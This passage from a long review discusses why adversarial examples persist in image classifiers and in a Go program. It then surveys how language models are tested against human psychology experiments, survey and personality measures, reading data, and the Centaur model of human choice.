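Three directions with variances of 1, 1 and 1 give 9/3, or 3. Variances of 8, 1 and 1 give 100/66, or about 1.5, because the first direction has most of the variance.

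The second estimate compares each sampled image's distance to its nearest neighbour in the sample with its distance to the second nearest. In *d* dimensions, the share of points whose second neighbour is at least 10% further away than the first is 1.1^(−*d*), which is 83% in two dimensions, 15% in 20 and practically zero in 500. The similarity of the two distances therefore indicates the dimension. Too few samples make the estimate too low, so the figures for networks are minimums.

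| CIFAR-10, out of 3,072 dimensions | Participation ratio | Neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of one category | about 10 | about 20 |
| Ordinary network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Most attack-resistant networks | about 250 | at least 150 |

CLIP gave a similar result on larger images. Its manifold for "a photo of a bedroom" had a participation ratio above 135,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for real photographs. Its manifold for a string of random letters was just as large.

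The word "exponential" refers to volume. If each dimension allowed ten distinguishable settings, a set with 20 dimensions would contain 10²⁰ images and one with 3,060 dimensions would contain 10³⁰⁶⁰. Nearly all the images that the network labels as cats would then be images that no person would label as cats.

A set that extends in almost every direction comes close to almost every image. Salvatore and colleagues illustrate this with a randomly placed *d*-dimensional ellipsoid in a space of *D* = 3,072 dimensions. Each direction in which the ellipsoid has no extent adds an average of 1/6 to its squared distance from a random image, for a total of (*D* − *d*)/6. This total is about 509 when *d* = 20, almost the same as the 512 between two random images, but only 2 when *d* = 3,060. A further term covers directions in which the ellipsoid extends, but not far enough to reach the image. With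 that term included, the squared distance falls from about 500 to about 50 as *d* approaches *D*.

The ellipsoid does not fully explain successful attacks. A standard attack may change each number by at most 8/255, so the squared distance is at most about 3, far less than 50. But in real networks, the measured distance fell towards zero as the dimension rose.

If this account is right, adversarial examples are hard to remove because the network's "cat" set is close to any dog photograph in a vast number of directions, and training against some of them leaves the network vulnerable in the others. To remove the adversarial examples, developers would have to shrink the whole set from thousands of dimensions to something like the human number. Across 18 networks, those that resisted attacks better had manifolds of lower dimension. In one of the most resistant, people can recognise some of the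 sampled images of deer, dogs and horses, and those categories had participation ratios between 80 and 140.

This evidence has three weaknesses. First, it is a correlation, so adversarial training might lower the dimension and improve resistance separately. Second, the sampling method itself creates part of the link between dimension and distance. If a network accepts an image after only a slight change to random pixels, the sample will keep nearly all the variety of the random pixels, and its participation ratio will be close to the maximum. Third, the human figure comes from photographs, not people's judgements. People also recognise cartoon cats, and photographs of cats with a little noise on every pixel, so the true human set must be more varied than the photographs. Allowing for that would narrow the gap between 10 and 3,060 but probably would not close it.

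### Beyond images

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though it was not good at Go in general. It won mainly by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. KataGo did not recognise the danger until it was too late to save the stones. This weakness had not shown up in ordinary games because ordinary opponents rarely create such positions. Human experts learned the method and beat KataGo without help from a computer. A follow-up study, *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), tested three defences, and newly trained opponents defeated all of them.

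Strings of text that mean nothing to people can also change a language model's behaviour, and Salvatore and colleagues suspect there are exponentially many such strings.

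## Running psychology experiments on language models

Psychologists have spent decades designing experiments that reveal how people reason. Many of these experiments consist only of some text and a question, which researchers can also give to a language model to compare its answers with people's. Many have no correct answer, so the model's score depends on how closely its answers match the human responses, including their biases and disagreements.

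### From instructions to a score

CogGym, a collection of 258 experiments that Wu and colleagues released in September 2026, includes the number game, a classic test of how people generalise from examples. Participants see a few numbers produced by an unknown computer program and judge whether another number is likely to come next. In one trial, the program has produced 15, 39 and 35, and participants judge whether 41 is likely.

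The model gets the same instructions, numbers and answer options as people, in one message. A second message, identical in every experiment, tells the model that it is a participant in a cognitive science experiment and must reply in a fixed format, so a program can extract the answer. The model gets each question ten times.

In this trial, 2 of 11 people said that 41 was likely. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 said so in every run, because all the numbers were odd. People seem to weigh the odd-number rule against the possibility that the program favours numbers in the teens and thirties.

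To show how the scoring works, the table adds four invented trials to the real one:

| Next number | People who say it is likely | Model runs that say it is likely |
|---|---|---|
| 33 | 80% | 100% |
| 37 | 90% | 100% |
| 36 | 20% | 0% |
| 80 | 5% | 0% |
| 41 (real trial) | 18% | 100% |

Wu and colleagues pair the human and model percentages for every answer option, here both "likely" and "unlikely", then square the correlation between them. The result, R², would be 1 if the model's percentages rose and fell exactly in line with people's. It is 0.97 on the four invented trials but 0.40 once the real trial is added, so a single disagreement can change the score greatly in a short experiment.

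For ratings on a scale, the calculation uses the average human rating and the average model rating of each item. R² ignores any constant difference between them, so a model that rated every character in a set of stories 20 points more blameworthy than people did could have an R² of 1.

### The experiments of 2023

In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2023), Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz gave an early OpenAI model the short written problems that psychologists use to expose errors of judgement. GPT-3 did as well as people or better on many of them, and made some of the same mistakes. But small changes to the problems could make its answers much worse, and it failed a test of causal reasoning.

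Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski tracked such mistakes across successive models. They used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, like the one in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. As OpenAI's models grew, they gave the tempting answer more often. The ChatGPT models that followed, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, were more accurate and less human-like. They mostly answered correctly, even when the researchers prevented them from reasoning in writing first. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) suggests that post-training may be responsible for this change, because it rewards correct and coherent answers and so may suppress intuitive ones.

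Tomer Ullman tested GPT-3.5 on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. In a standard story, a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate", and a character who cannot see inside reads the label. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that she would expect chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model still predicted that she would believe it held chocolate. He argued that failing such a simple variation should count for more than passing the standard version, because a model can pass the standard version by following a familiar pattern.

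These tests have been public since 2023, so a current model may pass them because it has seen them. Models still have trouble with less familiar material. In one CogGym experiment, a picture showed pirates who walked straight to the spot where they dug for treasure, passing close to a map without picking it up. On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated how much the pirates already knew at 82 on average, while Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 28 and GPT-5.2 averaged 36. But GPT-5.2 wrote that the pirates had made a detour to fetch the map. It had misread the picture, so its low rating is poor evidence that it cannot reason about what others know.

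### CogGym

The studies of 2023 each tested a few models on a few tasks, which made their results hard to compare. CogGym takes its experiments from 100 published papers by more than 30 laboratories. The experiments cover everyday reasoning about objects, causes, other people's minds, moral blame and the meaning of what people say. An AI agent drafts a conversion of each experiment. A researcher then compares the draft with the original and sends back corrections until the two match, which takes about an hour on average.

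Wu and colleagues tested 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026. The table gives the average R² across experiments:

| | Text | Images | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Best model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Human ceiling | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

The video figure of 0.43 is doubtful. Gemini averaged 0.23 on the 62 video experiments with enough individual human answers to calculate split-half reliability, the same kind used for the ceiling. For the average over all 85 video experiments to be 0.43, the other 23 would have to average about 0.97, which is hard to believe. Wu and colleagues do not explain the difference. The lower figure also fits better with their remark that most video experiments fell between 0 and 0.3.

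Larger models matched people better. Among Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, R² on text rose from 0.12 with 2 billion parameters to 0.30 with 4 billion, 0.35 with 9 billion and 0.49 with 35 billion. Across the models whose size is public, size correlated with R² on text at 0.81. Once Wu and colleagues accounted for size, newer models did not fit significantly better on text or images, and fit only slightly better on video.

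OpenAI's models also did not improve on text, where GPT-4o scored 0.52 and the much newer GPT-5.2 scored 0.51. On images the score rose from 0.30 to 0.47. Over the same two years, models came close to full marks on standard tests of mathematics, science and programming. Wu and colleagues suggest that developers can train models on mathematics and code by checking the answers automatically, but have no such check for how much blame people would assign to someone.

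The fit was weakest for reasoning about physical objects, where Gemini averaged 0.33 on images and 0.24 on video. One task was to identify an object under a cloth by choosing between two uncovered objects. Of 29 people, 97% correctly chose a bicycle. Gemini and GPT-5.2 chose a table in all ten runs, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in nine. Gemini's explanation was that the cloth outlined a flat surface with four legs. It had apparently matched the visible outline, while people work out how a cloth would settle over each object. Wu and colleagues picked this example, like the number game and the pirates, from the most extreme disagreements, so it is not typical.

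How closely models matched people varied so much within each topic that an experiment's topic is a poor guide to how well a model will do. The match could differ widely even between experiments from the same paper. Claude and Gemini tended to match people well or badly on the same experiments, so replacing one leading model with another would probably not eliminate the mismatches.

The rerun of 15 experiments with 521 new participants suggests that the gap does not come only from unreliable human data or faulty conversions. The new participants' averages had an R² of 0.84 with the original ones, compared with 0.62 for Gemini. This difference of 0.22 is smaller than the gap between the best models and the ceilings, but it comes from comparing the model with a real second group of people. Gemini came closer than the new participants to the original answers in 3 of the 15 experiments. In two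 of the video experiments, it scored 0.15 and 0.21, while the new participants scored 0.82 and 0.92.

Contamination seems to have had little effect on the scores, since Gemini did not match people significantly better on studies whose titles it recalled better. Claude Opus 4.7 could name the source paper for only 5 of 175 experiments and still scored 0.55 on text.

### Whether the models are simply better than people

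A model can also differ from people by being right where they are wrong, as GPT-4 was on Hagendorff's puzzles. Wu and colleagues argue that this does not explain their results. Only 11 of the 258 experiments had accuracy figures. On those, people averaged 79% and Gemini 73%, and Gemini matched people's answers better when its accuracy was higher relative to theirs (correlation 0.72).

This evidence is weak because it comes from only 11 experiments. The difference in accuracy was not significant (p = 0.46), but a sample this small could miss even a sizeable difference, and the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from 0.19 to 0.93. The choice of experiments also makes a positive correlation likely, because Wu and colleagues looked for tasks that people do nearly optimally. When most people are right, a model that makes mistakes is both less accurate and less human-like. On tasks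 where most people are wrong, a model that answered correctly would be less human-like.

Wu and colleagues also point out that most of the other experiments ask for judgements with no correct answer, such as how much blame someone deserves, so a model cannot be superhuman at them. This is a better argument, though a model may still be more literal or more rigid than people. In another experiment, someone says a new laptop cost $51, and participants estimate the probability of ten possible prices. People gave $51 a probability of only about 19% and spread the rest over prices from $50 to about $1,000. Gemini gave $51 a probability of 100% in every run. Some of the human spread may come from participants who rated every price similarly, but few can have been as certain as Gemini.

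### Why repeated answers are not a crowd

R² compares averages, so it does not show whether a model reproduces the differences between people. Suppose three people rate someone's blame at 20, 50 and 80 out of 100, and a model answers 50 three times. Both averages are 50, but the model's answers do not vary. To measure this mismatch, Wu and colleagues calculate how far, on average, one set of answers would have to move along the scale to match the other. Here two answers would have to move 30 points and the third would not move, so the average is 20 points. Dividing that by the scale's length of 100 gives a divergence of 0.20, where 0 is a perfect match. For multiple-choice questions they use a different formula, also scaled from 0 to 1.

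People answer the same question differently because they have different experiences and values and interpret the question in different ways. When a model answers the same prompt again, its parameters and instructions stay the same, and only the random choice of tokens varies. If one answer is much more probable than the rest, nearly every run will produce it. GPT-5.2's repeated answers had 72% of the variability of human answers, Gemini's had 38% and Claude Opus's had 10%.

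Wu and colleagues therefore also asked each model to stop answering as one participant and estimate how a group of people would respond. The model then listed a probability for each answer. For Gemini, this changed the median divergence from human answers as follows:

| | Ten repeated answers | Estimated distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Images | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Video | 0.34 | 0.23 |

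Asking a model the same question repeatedly measures its own behavior, while asking it to estimate the distribution of human answers measures how well it predicts what people will do. CogGym's main divergence scores use the estimates, and its R² scores use the model's own answers. A model whose own answers hardly vary can therefore still do well on divergence if it predicts the variation in people's answers well. On text, the lowest average divergence for any model was 0.10, compared with 0.05 between two halves of the human participants and 0.28 for a baseline that treats every answer as equally likely. On video, the lowest was 0.25, only slightly better than the baseline's 0.29.

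Another way to create variety is to have the model answer in the role of many different people. In *Can Large Language Model–Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?*, Song and Hong (2026) gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b descriptions of 1,300 imaginary Koreans who matched the adult population in age, education, region and sex. For each one, the model rated 14 computer and smartphone skills on a four-point scale, and they compared the ratings with those of 6,245 real adults. The adults chose the lowest rating, "not at all", in 21.5% of answers about computers and 13.7% about mobile devices, while the model chose it in 0.2% and 0.3%, respectively.

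The difference was largest for people aged 60 or over with no more than a primary education. In this group, 86.3% of the real adults gave every computer skill the lowest rating, but none of the imaginary adults did. Song and Hong tried removing an instruction against stereotyping, reversing the order of the options and adding information about each person's use of technology, but none of these changes produced the missing low ratings. They tested only one model, at a low reasoning setting.

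Other models have the same problem. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested 37 models as survey respondents and found that their answers varied too little and were too consistent with one another. The best model scored 0.81 on an overall measure of resemblance to human survey data. A simple statistical formula, which had the advantage of being fitted to other people's answers, scored 0.82, and real answers from the same people scored 0.89.

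### What word prediction misses about reading

Psychologists also record what people do before they answer. When people read, their eyes stay longer on some words than on others and sometimes jump back. According to one theory, a word is difficult in proportion to its *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of its probability given the words before it. A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. Researchers can calculate surprisal with language models, which assign a probability to every possible next word.

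*Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty* (Timkey, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the theory on misleading sentences, such as "The hiker found the dog was a delightful companion." Readers tend to assume that the hiker found the dog, until the word "was" rules this out. Adding "that" after "found" prevents the mistake, so the researchers recorded the eye movements of 368 people to compare reading with and without "that".

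They also calculated surprisal with 409 versions of language models, including GPT-2 and other research models. Using ordinary sentences, they estimated how strongly surprisal affects each measure of reading, then predicted the extra difficulty of the misleading sentences. The table shows the results at the word that reveals the mistake, averaged over three types of sentence:

| Effect of the misleading wording | People | Closest model prediction |
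|---|---|---|
| Extra time on the word, when the reader then moves forward | 17 ms | 12 ms |
| Increase in how often readers jump back | 92% | 8% |
| Extra time before moving past the word, when the reader jumps back | 313 ms | 29 ms |

The models' probabilities account fairly well for how quickly readers recognise a word and fit it into the sentence. But they greatly underestimate the difficulty when readers go back to reread, probably to repair a misunderstanding.

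No plausible surprisal values would close this gap. At the next word, readers who jumped back took 584 ms longer in the misleading sentences, with a 95% interval that starts at 441 ms. Timkey and colleagues use a lower bound of 419 ms in their calculation. Even at their highest rate, 12.4 ms per bit, a 419 ms difference would require the word's surprisal to differ by 34 bits between the two versions, making the word about 17 billion times less likely in one than in the other. The highest surprisal that the model with this rate gave to any word in the experiment was 25 bits.

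A curved relationship between surprisal and reading time would not solve the problem either, because a rule based on surprisal alone has to predict the same time for any two words with the same surprisal. Timkey and colleagues compared ordinary and misleading sentences at words matched for surprisal, between 12 and 15 bits. In the trials where readers jumped back, they took an average of 802 ms to get past the next word in ordinary sentences and 1,840 ms in misleading ones.

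Timkey and colleagues did not test current chat assistants, but more capable models may not do better. Among the models they tested, those with more parameters and more training data predicted smaller effects, which made them less like people. Larger models' word predictions also fit people's reading times worse on ordinary text. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (Oh, Zhu and Schuler, 2025) tested whether this was because large models had memorised the texts used in reading studies. Its results from models whose training data barely overlapped with those texts suggest that memorisation was not the cause. So although larger models give more human-like answers in CogGym, their expectations about the next word are less human-like, perhaps because they predict text better than any reader can.

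### Whether a questionnaire measures the same trait

Researchers also give models personality questionnaires and report, for example, that a model is more agreeable than the average person. This comparison is valid only if the questionnaire has *measurement invariance*, meaning that people and models with the same level of a trait would give the same answers, apart from chance. Without it, a model could score higher than people on agreeableness without being more agreeable.

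A simple bias can violate this condition. Suppose a questionnaire measures how outgoing someone is with two statements, "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", rated from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). Scorers reverse the second answer, so 1 becomes 5 and 5 becomes 1. A very outgoing person who answers 5 and 1 gets an average of 5. A model that agrees with everything answers 5 and 5 and gets an average of 3, so it appears moderately outgoing even though its score reflects a habit of agreeing.

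Real models show this bias. In 2023, Florian Dorner and colleagues gave three models a questionnaire on the Big Five, the most widely used set of personality traits. The models agreed with opposite statements strongly enough to shift scores by up to 1.5 points, according to the summary in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026).

Researchers can test whether a questionnaire measures the same trait in a model as in people by using *factor analysis*, which finds groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together across respondents. People who enjoy parties usually also like meeting strangers, so questions about the two form a group, or factor, that psychologists interpret as a trait. If the same questions do not group together in a model's answers, their combined score does not measure that trait in the model.

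*Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) compared 365 people with about 400 runs each of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo on a questionnaire with ten questions for each of six traits. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some questions in every run, which made factor analysis of its answers impossible. When the researchers tried to fit the expected six factors to the other models' answers, GPT-3.5's produced impossible correlations above 1, and the calculation for GPT-4 found no solution. On a second questionnaire, about traits such as cruelty and entitlement, the answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed no sign of any common factor.

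The expected factors fitted the human answers only moderately well, although the groups that emerged from those answers were mostly sensible. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) uses this kind of result to defend giving questionnaires to models. It notes that measurement invariance often fails between human cultures too, and concludes that testing for invariance is irrelevant to what a model can do. But psychologists have reason to distrust a comparison of two cultures' average scores when invariance fails between them, and the same caution should apply to models.

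Münker (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs through Survey Item Factor Correlation*, compared language models with people using a 32-question survey about four styles of humour. He calculated the correlation between every pair of questions, which gives 496 numbers for each group, and measured how closely the groups' numbers matched. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, samples of 100 people matched one another at 0.82 on average. Six open-weight models matched people at about 0.05.

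However, a figure near zero was likely because of how the study created its respondents. Answers to two questions can correlate across respondents only if the respondents differ in some lasting way. Münker's respondents were 1,000 runs of the same model, each answering one question at a time with access to only its last five answers. Little could make one run's answers consistently more favourable to teasing than another's. The result shows that repeated runs do not behave like a population of people, but not that the model has failed to learn how styles of humour correlate. The same objection partly applies to Peereboom and colleagues, who also treated runs of one model as a population.

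Models do much better when the researcher supplies the differences between people. *From Five Dimensions to Many* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the Big Five answers of 816 people, one person at a time, and asked the models to answer nine other questionnaires as that person would. The correlations between questionnaires in the models' answers strongly resembled those in the human data.

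A model with questionnaire answers in its prompt might repeat them when a new question looks similar. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) checked for this in an experiment with 272 people. If the models were copying, they should have reproduced the correlations between traits best when both traits came from the questionnaire in the prompt, but they did not consistently do so.

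A model can therefore have learned how traits go together in people without having those traits itself. It needs to have learned this to simulate survey respondents, but anyone who wants to predict the model's own behavior needs evidence that it has the traits.

Other formats may suit models better than agreeing or disagreeing with statements. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) reviews repeated failures to find the same factors in models' questionnaire answers as in people's, but describes two exceptions. One group inferred models' values from text the models had written freely, and the values largely formed the pattern psychologists find in people. Another group added detailed situations in which the model had to choose what to do, and its choices produced sensible relations between traits, such as lower agreeableness alongside stronger manipulative or callous traits.

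## What a close fit to human behaviour does and does not show

Unlike the general-purpose models tested on CogGym, Centaur was specially trained to answer as people do in experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues built it by training an ordinary language model on choices that people had made in psychology experiments. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), they report that it predicts new people's choices better than the models psychologists had designed for the purpose, and they present it as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. Critics reply that a model trained to imitate choices will look human on any test of choices, however it works inside.

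### How Centaur learned

The training data, Psych-101, cover 160 experiments, 60,092 people and 10,681,650 choices. Binz and colleagues rewrote each person's session as text, with the instructions first and then what the person saw and chose on every trial. Most of the experiments are about learning and decision-making, such as choosing repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payouts.

The team kept the parameters of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15% of the total. Training adjusted the new parameters to raise the probability of each human choice, given everything earlier in the session. An earlier version of the paper, *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024), looked for signs that Llama had memorised the experiments and found none, but it checked only the text before each session's first choice, which does not include the human responses.

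### How well it predicts choices

The score is the *negative log-likelihood*, the average surprisal of people's choices in natural-log units instead of bits. A choice to which the model gave a probability of 80% has a surprisal of 0.22, compared with 0.69 at 50% and 2.30 at 10%, so lower scores are better.

Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the people in each experiment and tested it on the other 10%. They then tried experiments that were not in the training data. The table compares Centaur with the original Llama and with cognitive models, which are small sets of equations that psychologists write for one kind of task:

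| | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Third slot machine added | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

A model that always gave the actual choice a probability of 64% would score 0.44, and one that always gave it 57% would score 0.56. Scores in different rows are not comparable, because the tasks differ in how many answers are possible.

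Centaur was trained on a spaceship version of the *two-step task*, which comes up often in this dispute, and it still predicted people well when the new cover story replaced the spaceships with magic carpets. In the spaceship version, players choose one of two ships. Each usually flies to its own planet but goes to the other one 30% of the time. On the planet, players choose one of two aliens, who may give them treasure, and the chances of treasure change slowly. Some players repeat whatever led to treasure last time. Others plan using the flight odds, so if they find treasure after a rare flight, they switch to the ship that usually goes to that planet.

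The cognitive models had two disadvantages in these comparisons. Each used one set of parameters for everybody, while Centaur could read a person's earlier choices and adapt to them, for example when someone hardly ever switches. In the task with a third slot machine, the team reused parameters from a task with two machines, and the resulting 0.98 is not much better than guessing among three options (1.10). Centaur's biggest lead is therefore partly due to the poor performance of the model it was compared with.

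### Predicting from the sequence of choices

Suppose people choose between two buttons and repeat their previous choice 80% of the time. A program that always gives "same again" a probability of 80% will have an average negative log-likelihood of 0.8 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 1.61, or 0.50. That is a closer fit than the cognitive models' average of 0.56, even though the program has no information about the task.

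Xie and Zhu argue in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns like this. Centaur still beat the cognitive models when Xie and Zhu removed the task from the text and kept the record of past choices. On other tasks, it did worse than those models when they removed the record instead.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the prompts for the four tasks that Centaur had fitted best. They deleted the instructions, deleted everything except the choices, or replaced the instructions with an order to answer "J" every time. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks both without instructions and with the order to answer "J". It beat them on two tasks when given only the choices. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not understand the instructions and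 relies on superficial statistical cues.

The order to answer J is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the text still included the person's earlier choices, which showed that the person was not obeying it. Centaur was trained to predict what the person would do next, and those choices made ignoring the order the better prediction. The version with only the choices is stronger evidence, since it contained no task to understand. Even so, Centaur did significantly better with the full text than with any altered version, so it does use the rest of the session.

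Testing on new people doesn't rule out this kind of shortcut, because they have the same habits as the people in the training data. For its article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Live Science asked Centaur's makers about Liu and Ding's findings but had no response by publication. The 2025 paper by Binz and colleagues does contain a partial answer, though. They also let Centaur play by itself, feeding its own choices back to it instead of a person's. The "same again" program would do badly at this, since it would press one button about five times in a row, then the other, regardless of which gave the better reward. On a task with two slot machines, Centaur averaged 54.1 points and people 52.8. On the two-step task, its runs included both repeaters and planners, in a mix similar to that among people.

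These runs are the best evidence in Centaur's favour, but Centaur had trained on both kinds of task. Musslick (2025) also distinguishes predicting the next choice from producing a whole sequence of choices, and judges that Centaur is not yet a reliable substitute for human participants.

### Missing human limits

People can actively hold only about three or four items in mind, while a transformer can access everything in its prompt. The University of Bristol reports that Bowers and colleagues tested Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times and found both considerably different from people's (*Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*). Critics pointed out that Centaur recalled far too many digits and gave reaction times too fast for any human (O'Grady, 2025, in *Science*). *Centaur: A model without a theory* adds that simple changes to an experiment, or absurd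 instructions, make the model's behaviour wildly implausible.

Centaur was trained on Psych-101, which includes experiments in which people forget things. It could fit those data by giving wrong answers a higher probability where people tend to give them, without its own memory getting any worse. It might then reproduce human forgetting in a familiar experiment but show none in a new one.

Binz and colleagues report a link between the models' uncertainty and human response times. According to Hick's law, people take longer to choose when they are less certain. The team measured how evenly each model spread its probability over the options and used that to predict nearly four million response times. The *R*² was 0.87 for Centaur, 0.75 for Llama and 0.77 for the cognitive models. The 2024 version of the paper reported 0.58, 0.40 and 0.38. The later analysis took logarithms of both the uncertainty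 measure and the response times, which may account for the change. This type of *R*² also includes variation explained by consistent differences between groups in the data, such as slow and fast participants, so much of the 0.87 may have nothing to do with Centaur.

A more basic objection is that the spread of probabilities comes entirely from Centaur's predictions of choices. If Hick's law holds for people, any model that gets the choice probabilities right, even a table of how often people chose each option, will also predict their response times. The result is not evidence about how long Centaur itself takes, which doesn't depend on how hard people find the choice.

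### The brain data

Training on choices also made Centaur's internal activity a better predictor of brain scans. In scans of 94 people playing the two-step task, it predicted brain activity better than Llama did at every layer compared. The second test used scans of five people reading short sentences, a task that has little to do with Psych-101. The correlation with brain activity rose by only 0.007 (95% interval 0.0002 to 0.013), and no single layer showed a significant gain. The 2024 version of the paper called this increase marginal, and the 2025 version says the test was mainly meant to check that the match had survived the extra training. The good evidence therefore comes from a task that Centaur had been trained on with a different cover story, and in which both the model and the players had to keep track of the same choices and rewards.

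### The LAPITHS critique

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) calls inferring human mechanisms from human-level behaviour an "ascription fallacy". It presents LAPITHS, a framework for checking such inferences, and applies it to Centaur on the two-step task.

They first gave Centaur a score for cognitive plausibility. Half of it depends on whether the model has the mechanisms that theories of human learning require for the task. They listed four: updating after each reward, planning with the flight odds, holding information until the outcome arrives, and a limited memory. Centaur got credit only for holding information, which is worth a sixth of this part. The other half combines the range of abilities a model covers (0.37) with how well it matches human performance (0.96):

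0.5 × 0.17 + 0.25 × 0.37 + 0.25 × 0.96 = 0.42

Varying the weights by 30% gave totals between 0.32 and 0.51. But two of the zero scores are assumptions. Da Pelo and colleagues gave no credit for updating because Centaur's parameters stay fixed during a session, and none for planning because it has no explicit table of flight odds. A network can track rewards and odds in its internal activity as it reads, and they did not check whether Centaur does this.

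The researchers next tested whether models without Centaur's training could fit people's behaviour about as well. Five general-purpose models, given a description of the task, scored between 0.54 (Llama 4 Maverick) and 0.58 (DeepSeek-R1), compared with Centaur's published 0.51, where lower is better. The gap between Maverick and Centaur was not statistically significant (p = 0.095). But the description also listed which aliens would hand over treasure on the current trial, which no human player could know. When the researchers removed this information, Maverick's score rose to 0.669 and GPT-5.1's to 0.688, close to the 0.693 that guessing would give. The experiment therefore doesn't show that ordinary models can match Centaur on equal terms.

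Da Pelo and colleagues also had three models write down predicted activity for 14 brain regions after each choice. The predictions correlated with real scans at 0.86 to 0.93, while Centaur's correlation peaked at about 0.37. They do not treat the two figures as comparable, and they acknowledge that a model could score well by copying the example of typical values in the prompt every time, because some regions are always more active than others. Copying would not help with Centaur's measure, which is how well it predicts changes within each region from one moment to the next.

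### What prediction is good for

*Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that even a perfect imitation of human behaviour might explain nothing. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) also distinguishes prediction from explanation, though it praises the Psych-101 dataset for putting so many experiments into one format.

Binz and colleagues give an example of how prediction can help. In one experiment, people chose between two products, each rated good or bad by four experts of differing reliability. The language model DeepSeek-R1 generated the hypothesis that people choose the product with more good ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. On a measure of misfit where lower is better, this rule scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5. The team then looked at choices that Centaur predicted and the rule missed, in which people had preferred a product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable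 expert liked it. A new rule that combined the number of good ratings with the experts' reliability scored 71.7.

This use of Centaur depends only on good predictions, not on Centaur making them as a human would. The new rule should still be tested on new people, because the team seems to have used the same participants to find the flaw and to evaluate the fix.

### Tests that separate imitation from a shared process

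A test can distinguish a model that shares human cognition from one that imitates human behaviour only if the imitator would probably fail it. Predicting new people's choices in familiar experiments doesn't meet this standard, and neither does predicting response times from choice probabilities, because Centaur can do well on both by doing what it was trained to do. Changing the cover story from spaceships to carpets is only slightly better. Success would show that the model doesn't depend on the word "spaceship", but a model that had merely learned a habit of repeating choices could apply it unchanged to carpets.

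Altered instructions are a better test if the text contains no earlier choices and the model has to play by itself. For example, researchers could tell both people and Centaur to find the slot machine that pays least. People can do this easily, while a model that relies on the usual pattern of choices would tend to choose the machine that pays most.

Tests of human limits set tasks beyond what people can do. People's recall collapses as researchers lengthen a list of digits, so a model whose recall holds up must store the digits differently. A model that outputs reaction times no nervous system could produce must also work differently from people. Failing such a test is stronger evidence of a difference than passing is of a similarity. The language models that Hu and Lewis studied got worse at a memory task much as people do, but the weaker ones had misunderstood the task.

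New tasks are most informative when little in them resembles the training data. Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, applied this idea to individuals. They collected papers by 217 AI researchers and asked models to reason about a problem from each researcher's latest topic as that person would. Their main tests used the 100 researchers whose papers human annotators had processed. Another model, GPT-5-nano, rated the results from 1 to 5 on five kinds of consistency with the researcher's thinking, such as how they frame problems and which trade-offs they prefer. The averages of the five ratings were:

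| What the model received | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No papers | 3.09 | 3.52 |
| Another researcher's papers | 2.88 | 3.36 |
| The researcher's papers on earlier topics | 3.12 | 3.56 |
| The researcher's papers on the same topic | 3.58 | 4.03 |
| The researcher's actual reasoning | 3.71 | 4.17 |

If the models had picked up a researcher's way of thinking from the earlier papers, those papers should have helped them with the new topic. They raised the ratings by only 0.04, while papers on the same topic raised them by about 0.5. This fits with the models imitating content, but papers on the same topic also supply facts about the problem, which would help anyone. The ratings may also be too coarse to detect a personal style, since even a model that was given the researcher's actual reasoning scored well below 5.

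## Comparing internal representations and computations

Researchers can compare what happens inside people and models, as well as behaviour. They can record every unit of a network, but for people they must use brain recordings or infer representations from judgements.

A second difficulty is that no unit in a network corresponds to a particular neuron, so researchers cannot directly compare the activity of one with that of the other. Instead, they compare how items relate to one another within each system, or test whether activity in one system predicts activity in the other.

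### Comparing tables of distances

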